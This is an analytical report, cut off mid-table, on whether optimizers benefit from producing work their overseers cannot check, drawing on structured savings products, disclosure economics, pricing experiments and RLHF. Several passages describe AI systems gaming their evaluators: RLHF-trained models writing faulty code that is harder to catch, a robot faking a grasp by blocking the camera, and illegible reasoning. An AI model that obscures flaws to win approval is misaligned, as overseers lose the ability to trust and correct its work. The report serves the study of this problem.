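# When Optimizers Profit from Work Their Overseers Cannot Understand

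## What does it mean to be unable to check someone's work?

In early 2007, branches of the French bank Crédit Agricole sold households a savings product called Jayanne 4. After eight years, savers would get their money back plus the larger of two amounts. The first was 5% for each of the first three years, plus 5% for each later year in which the worst of four stock indices was at or above its starting level. The second was the average of half-yearly readings of the four indices' combined gain, capped at 100%. How could a saver judge whether this was a good offer?

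A saver could work out some of this with simple arithmetic. Three bonuses were certain, so anyone who held on for the eight years would receive at least 115% of the sum invested, and all eight bonuses would bring that to 140%. The average is harder to work out. If the four indices together rose steadily and ended 60% above their start, the sixteen half-yearly readings would average only about 32% above the start. The saver would then get more from the bonuses, provided that the worst index had failed no more than one of its five yearly tests.

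Valuing Jayanne 4's promise on the day of sale is much harder, because it requires the odds of each path its four indices might follow and how closely they move together. Célérier and Vallée (2016) quote the formula in full in *Catering to investors through product complexity*. They valued 141 products of the same family with the simulation methods that banks use, but chose products tied to a single index so they didn't have to assume anything about how several shares move together. Jayanne 4 paid 116% in 2015, or about 1.8% a year, one point above the minimum the formula allowed.

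The formula was public. According to the trade report *Best in France* (2007), 220,000 clients put €2.145 billion into the fund, the largest of its kind launched in France, and a marketing manager of the group said it took care that clients "truly understand and are comfortable with" its products. Perhaps clients did understand the fund well enough for some purposes. Crédit Agricole's (2007) announcement presented it as a way into the stock market with a capital guarantee and the tax breaks of life insurance, and a buyer could find the guarantee in one line of the formula. But checking the guarantee was different from checking whether the money would have done better in the plain insurance contract that clients were leaving.

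### Legible to whom?

The saver's position is common. A regulator has to approve a bank's risk model without having built it, and a company that trains AI models has to decide whether a long answer from its own model is right. Economists and computer scientists both study such cases but use different words, so this report needs some definitions. An *artifact* is the piece of work being judged, such as a contract, a program, a proof or an answer. An *overseer* is whoever must decide whether to accept it. An *optimizer* is a person, firm or training process that keeps whatever scores best on some measure. Examples include a bank that keeps offering the products that sell and the procedure that tunes a chatbot on people's ratings. An overseer who approves work that is wrong or harmful commits a *false acceptance*.

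*Legibility* is how easily a given overseer can follow an artifact and check that it is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) uses the word for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check" and distinguishes it from explainability. An explanation describes how the model reached its answer, right or wrong, and may be as hard to follow as the reasoning itself. A legible solution lets the reader check whether the answer is correct, regardless of how the model reached it.

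Legibility depends on the reader. The leading AI developers now report the legibility of their models' chains of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers, but they define legibility differently. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 4 for whether a person with the user's command of the language could follow the working without outside help. The reader may also be a machine. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself. The people responsible for an answer may not understand it even if it is legible to the model that checks it.

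Whether someone can check a piece of work also depends on how much time they have. Kirchner and colleagues gave their human judges 45 seconds to check a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave student programmers ten minutes to check each program. Most of the students would presumably have made fewer mistakes with a few hours, so a legibility figure means little without its time limit.

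Whether someone can check a piece of work also depends on the question they are asking. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) builds this condition into a formal definition of understanding. A saver could understand Jayanne 4 well enough to see whether the capital would come back, but could barely tell whether the product was worth its price. Even the return of capital depended on whether the guarantor could pay, which no study of a payoff formula can settle. Célérier and Vallée note that when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, Swiss savers lost everything they had put into 700 million francs' worth of "capital guaranteed" products.

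### Required and added complexity

Work can be hard to follow simply because the task is hard. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the building of software into essential tasks, which work out the program's conceptual structure, and accidental tasks, which express that structure in a programming language and fit it to the machine. Other artifacts allow a similar distinction between *required complexity*, which the task demands, and *added complexity*, which is everything beyond that. Brooks was thinking of clumsy tools, though, and did not need to assume that anyone benefited from the accidental part.

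The line is easy to define but often very hard to find in a given artifact. For example, the half-yearly averaging in Jayanne 4 protects the saver against a crash in the last month before the payout. It also cuts the gain from a steady rise roughly in half, which makes the promise cheaper for the bank to supply, and it makes the product hard to compare with an ordinary index fund. The contract's wording is consistent with the averaging being there to protect the saver or to benefit the bank.

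Célérier and Vallée describe two theories of why banks sell complex financial products. The first is that complex products let people share risks better and give investors a closer match to what they want. The second is that banks use complexity to obscure unattractive features, make comparison laborious, or advertise a high best-case return. Both theories fit the growth of complexity over the years and its link with risk. Célérier and Vallée favored the second because of patterns across the whole market, which a saver with a single brochure cannot see.

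An overseer who suspects padding could look for a simpler artifact that does the same job. Finding one proves that the rest was padding, but a failed search proves very little, because an overseer able to build the simpler version would hardly have needed the optimizer. When the artifact is a computer program, a theorem also rules out any general procedure for finding the shortest program that produces a given output.

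People can also disagree about what counts as "the same job." Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the legibility problem with sorting code that gives up clarity for efficiency. The complexity of the same code is required if the customer needs the speed and added if the customer doesn't.

### How a model learns from ratings

In AI, the optimizer that has raised the most concern about approval and legibility is a training procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the standard recipe to newcomers. The recipe starts with a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and an *evaluator*, a person or another model whose judgements are used in training, marks which answer is better.

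Human judgement costs too much to use at every step, so developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that predicts what people would prefer. In the usual version it gives each answer a score r, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B follows from the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, and if one leads by two points, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit the choices people made. The model in training then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the parameters of the model that wrote them so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats many times, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from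 the starting model.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early success in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips. Making the choices took less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice. The method is attractive because it requires so little human time, but the robot therefore spent nearly all its practice trying to satisfy a prediction of human judgment.

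Nothing in this loop measures *true quality*, which is what the overseer wants. Wen and colleagues separate three quantities: true quality (for a program, whether it passes a full set of tests), the rating a person with limited time would give, and the reward model's score. The person's rating can differ from true quality, and the reward model's score can differ from that rating.

The reward model may represent evaluators' judgments poorly. Lambert writes that the score typically keeps climbing while true quality peaks and then declines, and that in bad cases the model ends up repeating itself or switching languages. A developer who reads a few of those answers will notice the problem immediately. The evaluators may also be wrong. If they approve bad answers that look good, a reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly will reproduce their mistake, and a developer who reads the answers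 may well make the same mistake.

Complexity can make faults harder for evaluators to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators catch 90% of faulty programs that are plainly written and 50% of those that are tangled. Faulty programs then pass 10% of the time if plain and 50% if tangled, so a training procedure that makes approved answers more likely will favour the tangled ones among faulty programs. It may not favour tangled programs overall, because evaluators may also reject correct work they cannot follow, and a sufficiently suspicious evaluator would reverse the effect. Wen and colleagues did find that RLHF made their models' faulty programs harder to read, but the arithmetic alone does not guarantee that result.

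### Three routes to illegible work

A producer may hide a flaw on purpose. In this route, the producer knows about the flaw and expects the overseer to miss it. The law is written for this case. Célérier and Vallée record that authorities fined UBS in the United States and Santander in Spain, among others, for misleading buyers of structured products, though these fines do not establish that the sellers used complexity to mislead them.

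A selection process can produce the same result without any such knowledge. OpenAI reports that a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The robot had no notion of a camera or of fraud. Some of the movements it tried looked like a grasp to the person watching, and the training kept those. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth. Similarly, if confusing products happen to sell well, a bank that repeats its best sellers and drops the rest will end up with confusing products, even if everyone in marketing sincerely believes that clients understand them.

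Work can also become illegible when its producer is rewarded only for correctness. Lambert notes that RLHF is now one of several training stages, and that a newer stage rewards answers a computer can verify, without human judgment. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way on school mathematics, using a program to compare its final answers with the known ones. The solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and late in training became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. The human judges checking them became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

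If the overseer could suddenly see every flaw, the bank that buried a charge would lose the sale and the robot would lose its reward, but the mathematics model's score would stay the same, because the judges' confusion had never earned it anything. Profiting from illegibility here means scoring higher because the overseer cannot see the work's flaws. The hidden flaw and the faked grasp fit that definition, but the unreadable mathematics does not, even though it leaves the overseer just as unable to check the work and may look exactly the same on the page.

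The difference affects which remedies work. Punishing deceit will not change a selection process in which no one is deceiving anyone, and a model will not write more clearly because evaluators are better trained if its score doesn't depend on their judgment. In both finance and AI, the question is whether an optimizer that depends on an overseer's approval will drift towards more complex work because complexity helps flawed work get approved, and what requirements on the work would prevent this.

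## When does it pay to make work harder to understand?

### Why it should never pay

Economists have an old argument that obscurity should not help a producer. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes it with a box of apples. Buyers can see from the box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six," a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

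In the unravelling argument, a seller whose box holds the maximum of 100 apples gains by saying so. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 also gains by disclosing the number, and the same reasoning applies all the way down to zero. Buyers only have to assume the worst that is consistent with what they have heard. The result holds without competition or a reputation to protect, since Grossman's sellers include a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

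Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a salesman whose commission rises with the size of the buyer's order. The salesman knows several facts about the product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. If the buyer thinks correctly about the salesman's motives, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism."

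An overseer can sometimes infer that work is bad from the fact that it is hard to follow. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) proves a version of this argument in a model where a designer chooses how good a product is and whether to simplify it, and a consumer then accepts or rejects it. If simplifying always lets the consumer see the quality perfectly, designers make only good products and simplify every one, and the consumer accepts them all. A designer cannot hide a bad product by leaving it complex, because the consumer knows that anyone with a good one would have simplified it.

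The word "perfectly" matters because Grossman limits the argument to facts that are easy to communicate and verify. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers. Explaining that contribution to a patient might take four years of medical school. The doctor could quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," but the patient could not check it. A patient who assumed the worst about every doctor whose knowledge was hard to explain would turn away the good ones too.

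Milgrom's proof also requires a buyer who can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom then considers a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman can do best by reporting the most favourable facts, up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This assumption is correct, so the buyer is not deceived, but the buyer no longer knows what the other facts are. An evaluator with ten minutes to check a long program is in much the same position.

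In Grossman's account, a seller who finds explanation too expensive can instead promise compensation if things go wrong. A lawyer who asks for $1,000 after a defeat and $10,000 after a victory doesn't need to explain every past case to the client. If the compensation covers the whole loss, the client doesn't need to care how good the lawyer is, and a lawyer who offers less arouses suspicion. This works only if both sides can see whether the case was lost and the seller can pay. Swiss savers with "capital guaranteed" products had a promise of this kind, but it depended on Lehman Brothers, which failed.

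### Buyers who have to choose someone

Most households choosing a mortgage are probably not extremely skeptical, and the model in *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) requires much less of buyers. Several firms sell exactly the same good, and each chooses a price and how complicated to make it, for instance by splitting it into several fees. Informed buyers find the cheapest offer. The rest pick a firm at random, and more complicated prices leave more buyers uninformed. Since the good is the same everywhere, any complexity in its price is something the firms added.

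Chioveanu (2018), in *A more general model of price complexity*, solves a version with just two levels of complexity, simple and complex, which makes the mechanism easy to follow. Suppose there are n firms. An uninformed buyer comes to any given firm with probability 1/n, whatever it charges. An informed buyer comes for certain if the firm is the cheapest and otherwise never comes. Let q be the chance that the firm is the cheapest. If it makes its price complex and so turns one informed buyer into an uninformed one, its expected sales change by

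1/n − q

The change is positive when q is below 1/n. A firm with a low price is likely to be the cheapest and wants buyers to see that. A firm with a high price will rarely win an informed buyer, so it does better when buyers choose without knowing which firm is cheapest. High prices therefore go with high complexity, even though no firm has designed a worse product.

If every price were simple, competition would push prices down to cost, and any one firm could make money by complicating its price and raising it. But if every price were complex, a firm could win the informed buyers by switching to a simple, slightly lower price. In equilibrium, where no firm gains by changing its plan while the others keep theirs, each firm varies its price unpredictably, keeping it simple below a certain cut-off and making it complex above that.

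At the cut-off a firm is indifferent, so q must equal 1/n. The firm is the cheapest there only if all n − 1 rivals have priced above the cut-off. Write x for the chance that a rival does so, which is also the chance that it uses a complex price. Then x multiplied by itself n − 1 times equals 1/n, which gives

x = n^(−1/(n−1))

With two firms, each uses a complex price half the time. This rises to 58% with three firms, 63% with four and 77% with ten, and approaches 100% as more enter. Each new rival makes it harder to be the cheapest, so firms rely more on buyers who don't compare prices. More competition doesn't necessarily help buyers. In a case Chioveanu works out, where 60% of buyers would stay informed even if every price were complex, three firms together keep about 29% of what the good is worth to buyers, and ten keep about 32%. If all buyers were informed, competition would leave the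 firms with none of that value.

Carlin assumes that each complex price confuses the same number of additional buyers. Chioveanu relaxes this assumption by considering buyers who learn the jargon as they go, so that each further complex price confuses fewer people than the one before, and buyers who tire and give up, so that each further one confuses more. Firms add complexity as rivals enter in both cases, but buyers fare much worse if they learn. With ten firms, profits come to about 40% of the good's value if buyers learn, which is the most that firms could keep in this example, and about 6% if buyers tire.

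In the model, buyers do better when they tire easily, because widespread confusion then requires nearly every price to be complex, and a few simple prices clear up most of it. In one of Chioveanu's examples with a very large number of firms, each firm that prices simply cuts the number of confused buyers in half. So the amount of complexity in a market is a poor guide to how much buyers are losing. Educating buyers lowers prices in the model but leaves firms using complex prices exactly as often as before, so a regulator who judged the programme by how simple prices had become would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

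The weakest part of this theory is its assumption that uninformed buyers never notice that complex prices are high, even though in the model they always are. Chioveanu argues that people have little chance to learn this because they take out few mortgages in a lifetime and rarely change energy supplier. That is plausible for households but much less so for an evaluator who rates hundreds of answers a week. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* found the link between high prices and complexity in a laboratory market with simulated buyers who behaved as Carlin assumes, but the link was less clear with human buyers. Carlin's later work also reaches the opposite conclusion about competition. In Carlin and Manso (2009), *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication*, investors learn over time, and firms obfuscate less when there is more competition.

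### Complexity that informs

Complexity in Carlin's model is useless to the buyer, but a long technical answer may contain what an expert needs. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (Aghamolla and Smith, 2022) allows for both possibilities. In its model, a manager must report news about a company and wants the share price to be as high as possible. The manager can write the report in three ways. A simple report can be understood by all investors, but it leaves out detail and so sometimes fails to convey the news. A detailed report conveys the news in full, but only to sophisticated investors. A padded report contains no useful detail, which sophisticated investors can see, but other investors cannot tell it from a detailed one.

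In one of the paper's examples of this trade-off, half of investors are sophisticated, a simple report conveys the news 30% of the time, and a padded report conveys it to sophisticated investors 30% of the time. A randomly chosen investor then has a 50% chance of learning the news from the detailed report, 30% from the simple one and 15% from the padded one.

A manager with excellent news wants as many investors as possible to learn it, so they write a detailed report. A manager with terrible news pads the report. If the news is only moderately bad, the manager writes a simple report, because sophisticated investors would recognise padding and assume the news was terrible. Both the best and the worst news therefore appear in complex reports. In the equilibrium that exists for all values of the model's parameters, complex reports raise the share price on average and simple ones lower it.

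Aghamolla and Smith found this U-shape in American companies' quarterly reports from 1994 to 2019. They sorted the reports into ten groups by how the share price moved around the earnings announcement, and the groups with the largest rises and falls had the most complex text. But the differences were small. The group averages on the fog index, a standard readability score, were all within about a quarter of a point of 19.6. The share price is also an imperfect stand-in for what the manager knew. The pattern is consistent with strategic writing, but companies with dramatic quarters may just have more to explain.

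The unravelling argument doesn't apply here because Aghamolla and Smith assume that some managers have no choice about how they write, perhaps because the company's transactions are complicated and the law requires it to describe them. An investor who reads a complex report therefore can't be sure that the manager made it complex to hide something.

In the model, investors would get strictly more information if managers could not pad their reports, partly because managers with good news would no longer worry that a detailed report might look like padding. If so few investors are sophisticated that a simple report informs more people than a detailed one, managers report good news simply and pad their reports of the worst news. A complex report can therefore be a good sign when it is written for experts, but would be a bad sign if it were written for the general public.

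### An overseer who can refuse

Carlin's buyers always buy from somebody, but many overseers can turn work down. Asriyan and colleagues study this situation once they drop the assumption that simplifying makes quality perfectly visible. In their model, the designer earns more from a bad product than from a good one if the consumer accepts it. The consumer runs a check that is sometimes wrong, and it is wrong more often when the product is more complex. The consumer can see how complex the product is but cannot tell whether the designer made it that way.

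Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of products are good, that the consumer accepts anything more likely than not to be good, and that a product's complexity is not itself evidence of its quality. If the consumer's check is wrong 10% of the time, a product that fails it has only a 21% chance of being good, and the consumer rejects it. If complexity raises the error rate to 40%, a product that fails still has a 61% chance of being good, so the consumer accepts complex products whatever the result. If only 30% of products are good, even a complex product that passes this less reliable check has just a 39% chance of being good, so the consumer rejects every complex product.

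Complexity thus makes the consumer rely less on the check and more on prior beliefs. If the consumer is optimistic enough, even the designer of a good product will complicate it, since the consumer would accept it unchecked and a check could only lead to a mistaken rejection. Even the designer of a bad product will simplify it if the consumer is pessimistic enough, because a mistaken check is then the best hope of having it accepted. The familiar pattern, in which good products are simple and bad ones are complex, appears only between these extremes. Asriyan and colleagues prove that the reverse pattern never occurs.

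Consumers' beliefs also have to match what designers make. If consumers thought every product was good, they would accept everything, and designers would then make only bad ones. The market settles at a mixture in which good and bad products are equally profitable. Stronger demand makes products worse and more complex, because eager consumers are less choosy. Bringing designers' interests closer to consumers' eventually makes products better, but also more complex, because consumers who trust designers check less. Quality can therefore rise or fall as complexity grows.

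Asriyan and colleagues suggest that demand for safe investments and trust in financial advisers could explain the spread of the complex structured products that Célérier and Vallée documented. In the model, consumers trust designers more because products really have become better, so trust can explain the spread of bad products only if we also assume it was misplaced. Asriyan and colleagues also predict that laws requiring advisers to act in their clients' interests could improve products while making them more complex, a prediction no one had tested when they wrote.

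Asriyan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Carlin's about competition. In their model, a consumer who can easily find another designer is harder to please, so products become better and simpler. Carlin's firms use complexity to make products across the whole market harder to compare, and the confused buyer still buys. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, a designer's complexity obscures only that designer's product, and the consumer can reject it. A saver who has to put a lump sum somewhere this month is closer to Carlin's buyer, while a developer who can reject an AI model's answer and ask for another is closer to Asriyan and colleagues' consumer, at least if the next answer is likely to be any better.

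### A worked example

In the earlier example, faulty programs passed more often when they were tangled. The following version, which is this report's own and again uses invented numbers, is meant to show how suspicious an overseer would have to be to reverse that. An evaluator catches a flaw 90% of the time in simple work and 40% in complex work. The evaluator also rejects a share r of complex work without reading it. Correct work that the evaluator reads always passes, and a complex style doesn't change whether the work is correct.

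Flawed work passes 10% of the time if it is simple. If it is complex, the evaluator rejects it unread with probability r and otherwise passes it 60% of the time, so it passes with probability 0.6 × (1 − r). Complexity therefore helps flawed work whenever r is below 5/6, or about 83%. Correct work never benefits from complexity, because it always passes if it is simple and passes with probability 1 − r if it is complex.

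A producer who uses one style for everything has to weigh the gain on flawed work against the loss on correct work. If r = 0.1 and half of the work is correct, the evaluator accepts 72% of all the work in the complex style and 55% in the simple style. If 90% is correct at the same r, the simple style does better, with 91% accepted compared with 86.4% for the complex style. The two styles do equally well when about 81% of the work is correct.

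| Share of work that is correct | Accepted if simple | Accepted if complex (r = 10%) | Value of r at which complexity stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 64.8% | 49% |
| 50% | 55% | 72% | 31% |
| 70% | 73% | 79.2% | 17% |
| 90% | 91% | 86.4% | 5% |

The incentive to make work complex is strongest when the producer often fails, which is also when the overseer most needs the check to work. When half of the work is correct, switching from the simple style to the complex style raises the approval rate, but it also raises the share of accepted work that is flawed from 9% to 37.5%.

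A producer who knows which pieces are flawed can do better still by writing the correct ones simply and the flawed ones in the complex style. If half of the work is correct, the evaluator then accepts 77% of it all. This is risky, though, because an evaluator who noticed that every complex piece was flawed would reject all complex work, and the unravelling argument would apply again. A producer that doesn't know which pieces are flawed is harder to catch in this way. If training nudges a model towards one style for everything, its complex work is correct as often as its simple work would have been, so the style gives the evaluator no such clue.

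Rejecting all unclear work removes the incentive to make work unclear, and the table suggests that the evaluator need not reject all of it. But this rule also rejects correct work when a task requires complexity. Suppose that 20 tasks can only be done in a complex way and that half of the results are correct. With r = 0.1, the evaluator would accept nine correct results and about five flawed ones. Rejecting all 20 avoids the five flawed results but loses the nine correct ones, and the producer cannot recover them by changing its style.

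The example also holds r fixed, but a person who had been fooled a few times would presumably become more suspicious. In AI training this correction can be slow, because a reward model fitted to last month's ratings reproduces how suspicious the raters were then. Even if the model in training has since changed its style, that level stays the same until developers collect new ratings.

### The conditions

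Making work harder to follow is most likely to pay when:

- Producers of good work cannot cheaply prove that it is good. If they could, they would, and obscurity would give the others away.
- Overseers cannot treat complexity as a sign of a flaw, either because some good work has to be complex or because they judge too few cases to learn the connection.
- Overseers accept a good deal of what they cannot follow, because they trust the producer, want the product badly or have to choose something.
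- Complexity hides flaws well, and flaws are common or profitable enough to outweigh the good work that suspicious overseers reject.
- The producer does not have to pay when a flaw comes to light later.

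## Do people exploit complexity when nothing else differs?

In real markets, products with complicated prices usually differ from products with simple ones. Beckett (2024), in *Price Complexity in Laboratory Markets*, a study for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, points out that a product with additional fees typically has additional features too. People also choose what they buy, so the buyers of complicated and plain versions may differ. This makes it hard to tell from sales figures how complexity alone affects buyers. In a laboratory, the experimenter can make every product identical, tell everyone what it is worth, and vary only how hard the price or description is to read. Sellers then have no honest reason to make either one complicated.

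### True reports that are hard to read

Jin, Luca and Martin (2022), in *Complex Disclosure*, studied senders who had to tell the truth but could choose how complicated to make their reports. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender chose a report length from 1 to 20, and the computer generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A sender with a 3 could send "3" or a table of twenty positive and negative numbers that added up to 3. The other player, the receiver, had 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator.

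If d is the distance between the guess and the secret number, the receiver earned

110 − 20 × (d/2)^1.4

units, at 150 units to the dollar. A correct guess earned 110 units, a guess that was off by one earned 102, and a guess that was off by nine lost 54. The sender's pay followed the same formula, except that d was the distance between the guess and 10, whatever the secret number was. So receivers wanted to be right, and senders wanted receivers to guess high. Players switched between the two roles at random over 30 rounds, so they knew what the other side was after.

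By the unravelling argument, every sender with a 2 or higher should report it plainly, and receivers should take any long report to mean 1. But when 294 people, most of them undergraduates, played in Jin and colleagues' main sessions, only 43% of reports contained five numbers or fewer, and 38% contained fifteen or more.

| Secret number | Reports of 5 numbers or fewer | Reports of 15 numbers or more | Average guess |
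|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 73% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 19% | 62% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 34% | 39% | 5.2 |
| 7 | 58% | 20% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 80% | 9% | 9.6 |

Receivers who saw a single number were off by 0.24 on average. Those who saw twenty numbers were off by 1.28, and their guesses were too high by 0.66 on average. Part of this is because the computer guessed at random when a receiver ran out of time, which happened in almost 10% of the twenty-number rounds. Random guesses push the average up when most of the secret numbers are low. Without those rounds, the guesses were still too high by 0.48. The median guess was correct for every secret number, so complexity misled a minority of receivers, while the others got the sum right.

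That minority made complexity profitable for senders. Senders with a 2 earned about 18 units (roughly 12 cents) a round more than they would have under full unravelling. Some senders passed up this gain. When the secret number was 3 or lower, senders sent a short report 16% of the time in both halves of the game. Players who did this also tended, as receivers, to guess one too high when they saw a short report, which gave the sender a little extra. Jin and colleagues see this as some evidence of a social norm in favour of plain reporting. Such a norm would not restrain a selection process that simply keeps whatever scores best.

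After each round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report and the guess. This feedback helped receivers only a little. Their average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten, and Jin and colleagues found errors of about the same size overall in separate sessions without feedback. They contrast this with their earlier experiment, in which senders could stay silent and repeated feedback brought play close to full disclosure. This may be because receivers who get no report can reason only from the sender's motive, while a long report lets them work out their own answer and believe it.

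### Naive or overconfident?

Receivers might guess too high because they don't realise that senders tend to use long reports to hide low numbers. Or they might realise this but be overconfident in their own arithmetic. Among reports with fifteen or more numbers, the true number was 1, 2 or 3 in about 56% of cases and 7 in only 5%. So a receiver whose hurried sum comes to 7 should suspect a slip and guess lower, but one who is sure of their arithmetic will guess 7 anyway.

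After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked players what the average secret number had been when reports contained sixteen to twenty numbers. The average answer was 2.5 and the truth was 3.6, so players were, if anything, too suspicious. Only 12.6% of players overestimated the average, which is how Jin and colleagues define naivety. Yet when the same players were looking at such reports, their guesses averaged 4.2.

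A subset of 160 players also took a test of four sums, each with twenty numbers. About a third overestimated how many they had got right. While 72.5% believed they had solved at least three, only 63.8% had. Their estimates of how well other people had done were correct on average.

To compare the explanations, Jin and colleagues built a model of a receiver who does the sum with some chance of error, combines the result with beliefs about what long reports usually hide, and then guesses. They estimated the chance of error from the test rather than from the guesses they wanted to explain. The table shows how far guesses were from the truth on average, for long reports that receivers answered in time. A plus sign means the guesses were too high.

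| | Secret number 1–3 | Secret number 4–7 | Secret number 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receivers did | +0.77 | +0.10 | −0.89 |
| Model: correct beliefs about senders and own errors | +0.71 | −0.18 | −1.66 |
| Model: 12.6% of receivers naive | +0.73 | −0.15 | −1.55 |
| Model: all receivers naive | +0.87 | +0.09 | −0.82 |
| Model: overconfidence based on the test | +0.75 | +0.02 | −0.90 |

Even a receiver with correct beliefs guesses too high when the secret number is low, because there is little room to err in the other direction. Real receivers differ from such a receiver in the other two columns, where they were much less cautious. The measured amount of naivety explains little of this difference, while the measured overconfidence fits well. But a model in which every receiver is naive fits almost as well, so the guesses alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The evidence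 against naivety is what players said they believed, which they reported after the game and without pay for accuracy.

Jin and colleagues interpreted this evidence differently in successive versions of the paper. In the first, from June 2018, they concluded that receivers "correctly infer the strategic implications of complexity" but are overconfident. They again pointed to overconfidence in the October 2018 revision. The 2021 revision, which reports the same 294 players, added the 12.6% figure and a regression in which both naive and overconfident players overguessed by more. In the published abstract, they write only that mistakes "could be driven by" naivety or overconfidence.

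The later wording seems safer. The experiment shows clearly that receivers took their own sums nearly at face value, but less clearly why. They may have overrated their arithmetic, or they may have been so busy adding that they forgot what they knew about senders. The 2018 revision tested the second explanation and found little need for it once the model included overconfidence. In a small follow-up with no sender, Jin and colleagues told 70 players exactly how often each answer would occur. When the answer was a 1, they still guessed too high by 0.95 on average, compared with 1.33 in the game, but the sample was too small to tell whether the improvement was real.

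Warning people about a producer's motives may help if they are naive about them, but these receivers mostly knew the motives already. Someone who rates AI output could likewise know that long answers often contain mistakes that are hard to spot, and still trust their own reading of a particular long answer.

### One price, eight or sixteen

Jin and colleagues' receivers faced one sender at a time. Beckett's experiments add competition, which in the standard theory should protect buyers. At Gettysburg College, 216 participants traded in small markets with two sellers and two buyers. The objects were identical, and each cost the seller 100 tokens to supply and was worth 800 to the buyer. If buyers always choose the cheaper offer, sellers should undercut each other until the price is 100 tokens or just above.

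In one version, each seller posted a single price. In the others, each posted eight or sixteen sub-prices, and buyers did not see the total. The objects were the same, so a buyer who chose the more expensive offer made a mistake.

| | One price | Eight sub-prices | Sixteen sub-prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average asking price | 181 | 266 | 292 |
| Buyer mistakes | 1.2% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Average price paid | 159 | 236 | 272 |

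When the number of sub-prices increased from one to sixteen, asking prices rose by 62%, mistakes by 16.6 percentage points and prices paid by 71%. Sellers' profits nearly tripled. Most of the change occurred between one and eight sub-prices. When Beckett compared whole sessions, the most cautious test, mistakes still clearly rose from eight to sixteen, but chance could account for the further rise in prices. Even with a single price, sellers asked for far more than 100 tokens, so complexity explains only part of the gap between these markets and the theory.

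Sellers used most of the complexity available to them. Beckett scored how varied each seller's sub-prices were. The score was zero if they were all equal and highest if they were all different. The average was 2.7 out of 3 with eight sub-prices and 3.15 out of 4 with sixteen. This doesn't show that sellers wanted to confuse anyone, because the easiest way to fill in the software's form was to press a button that scattered a total at random across the sub-prices.

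Sellers who asked for higher total prices also used more varied sub-prices, which is better evidence of intent. The correlation was 0.39 in the eight-price version and 0.25 in the sixteen-price version. Some of this may be arithmetic, because sixteen different positive whole numbers add up to at least 136, so a seller with a lower total has to repeat some of them.

### Why a low price invites a higher one

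Beckett used the data to estimate how likely buyers were to choose each offer, then calculated a seller's most profitable reply to any rival. Suppose the rival charges 101 tokens. With single prices, the seller's best reply is to match it. Half the buyers then choose the seller, at a profit of one token each, so the seller earns an average of half a token per buyer.

With eight sub-prices, the best reply in Beckett's model is to ask for 114 tokens and vary the sub-prices as much as possible. Each sale then brings in 14 tokens, so the seller does better than by matching if more than one buyer in 28 picks the wrong offer. About one in eight did so in the eight-price markets. Only about one in 80 did when offers had a single price, so asking for 114 tokens there would earn less than matching.

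The best reply is only slightly above the rival's price because buyers make more mistakes when two totals are close. Beckett estimates that bringing the totals 10 tokens closer together raises the chance of a mistake by 1.9 percentage points. If the rival's price is high and complex, the best reply is a lower and simpler one, which wins the buyers who add correctly. Beckett found no single price that both sellers would want to keep, and notes the resemblance to Carlin's model, in which high-priced sellers make their prices more complex and low-priced sellers simplify theirs. This explains why prices stop falling before they reach cost, but not why they averaged well over 200 tokens, since sellers at that level could still gain by undercutting.

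Buyers did not learn to avoid mistakes, although a screen after every round showed them both totals. In the sixteen-price version, mistakes became slightly more common over the rounds. Beckett suggests that buyers may have improved while sellers got better at confusing them, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Four sellers instead of two

A second experiment, with 192 participants, compared markets with two and four sellers.

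| | One price | Sixteen sub-prices |
|---|---|---|
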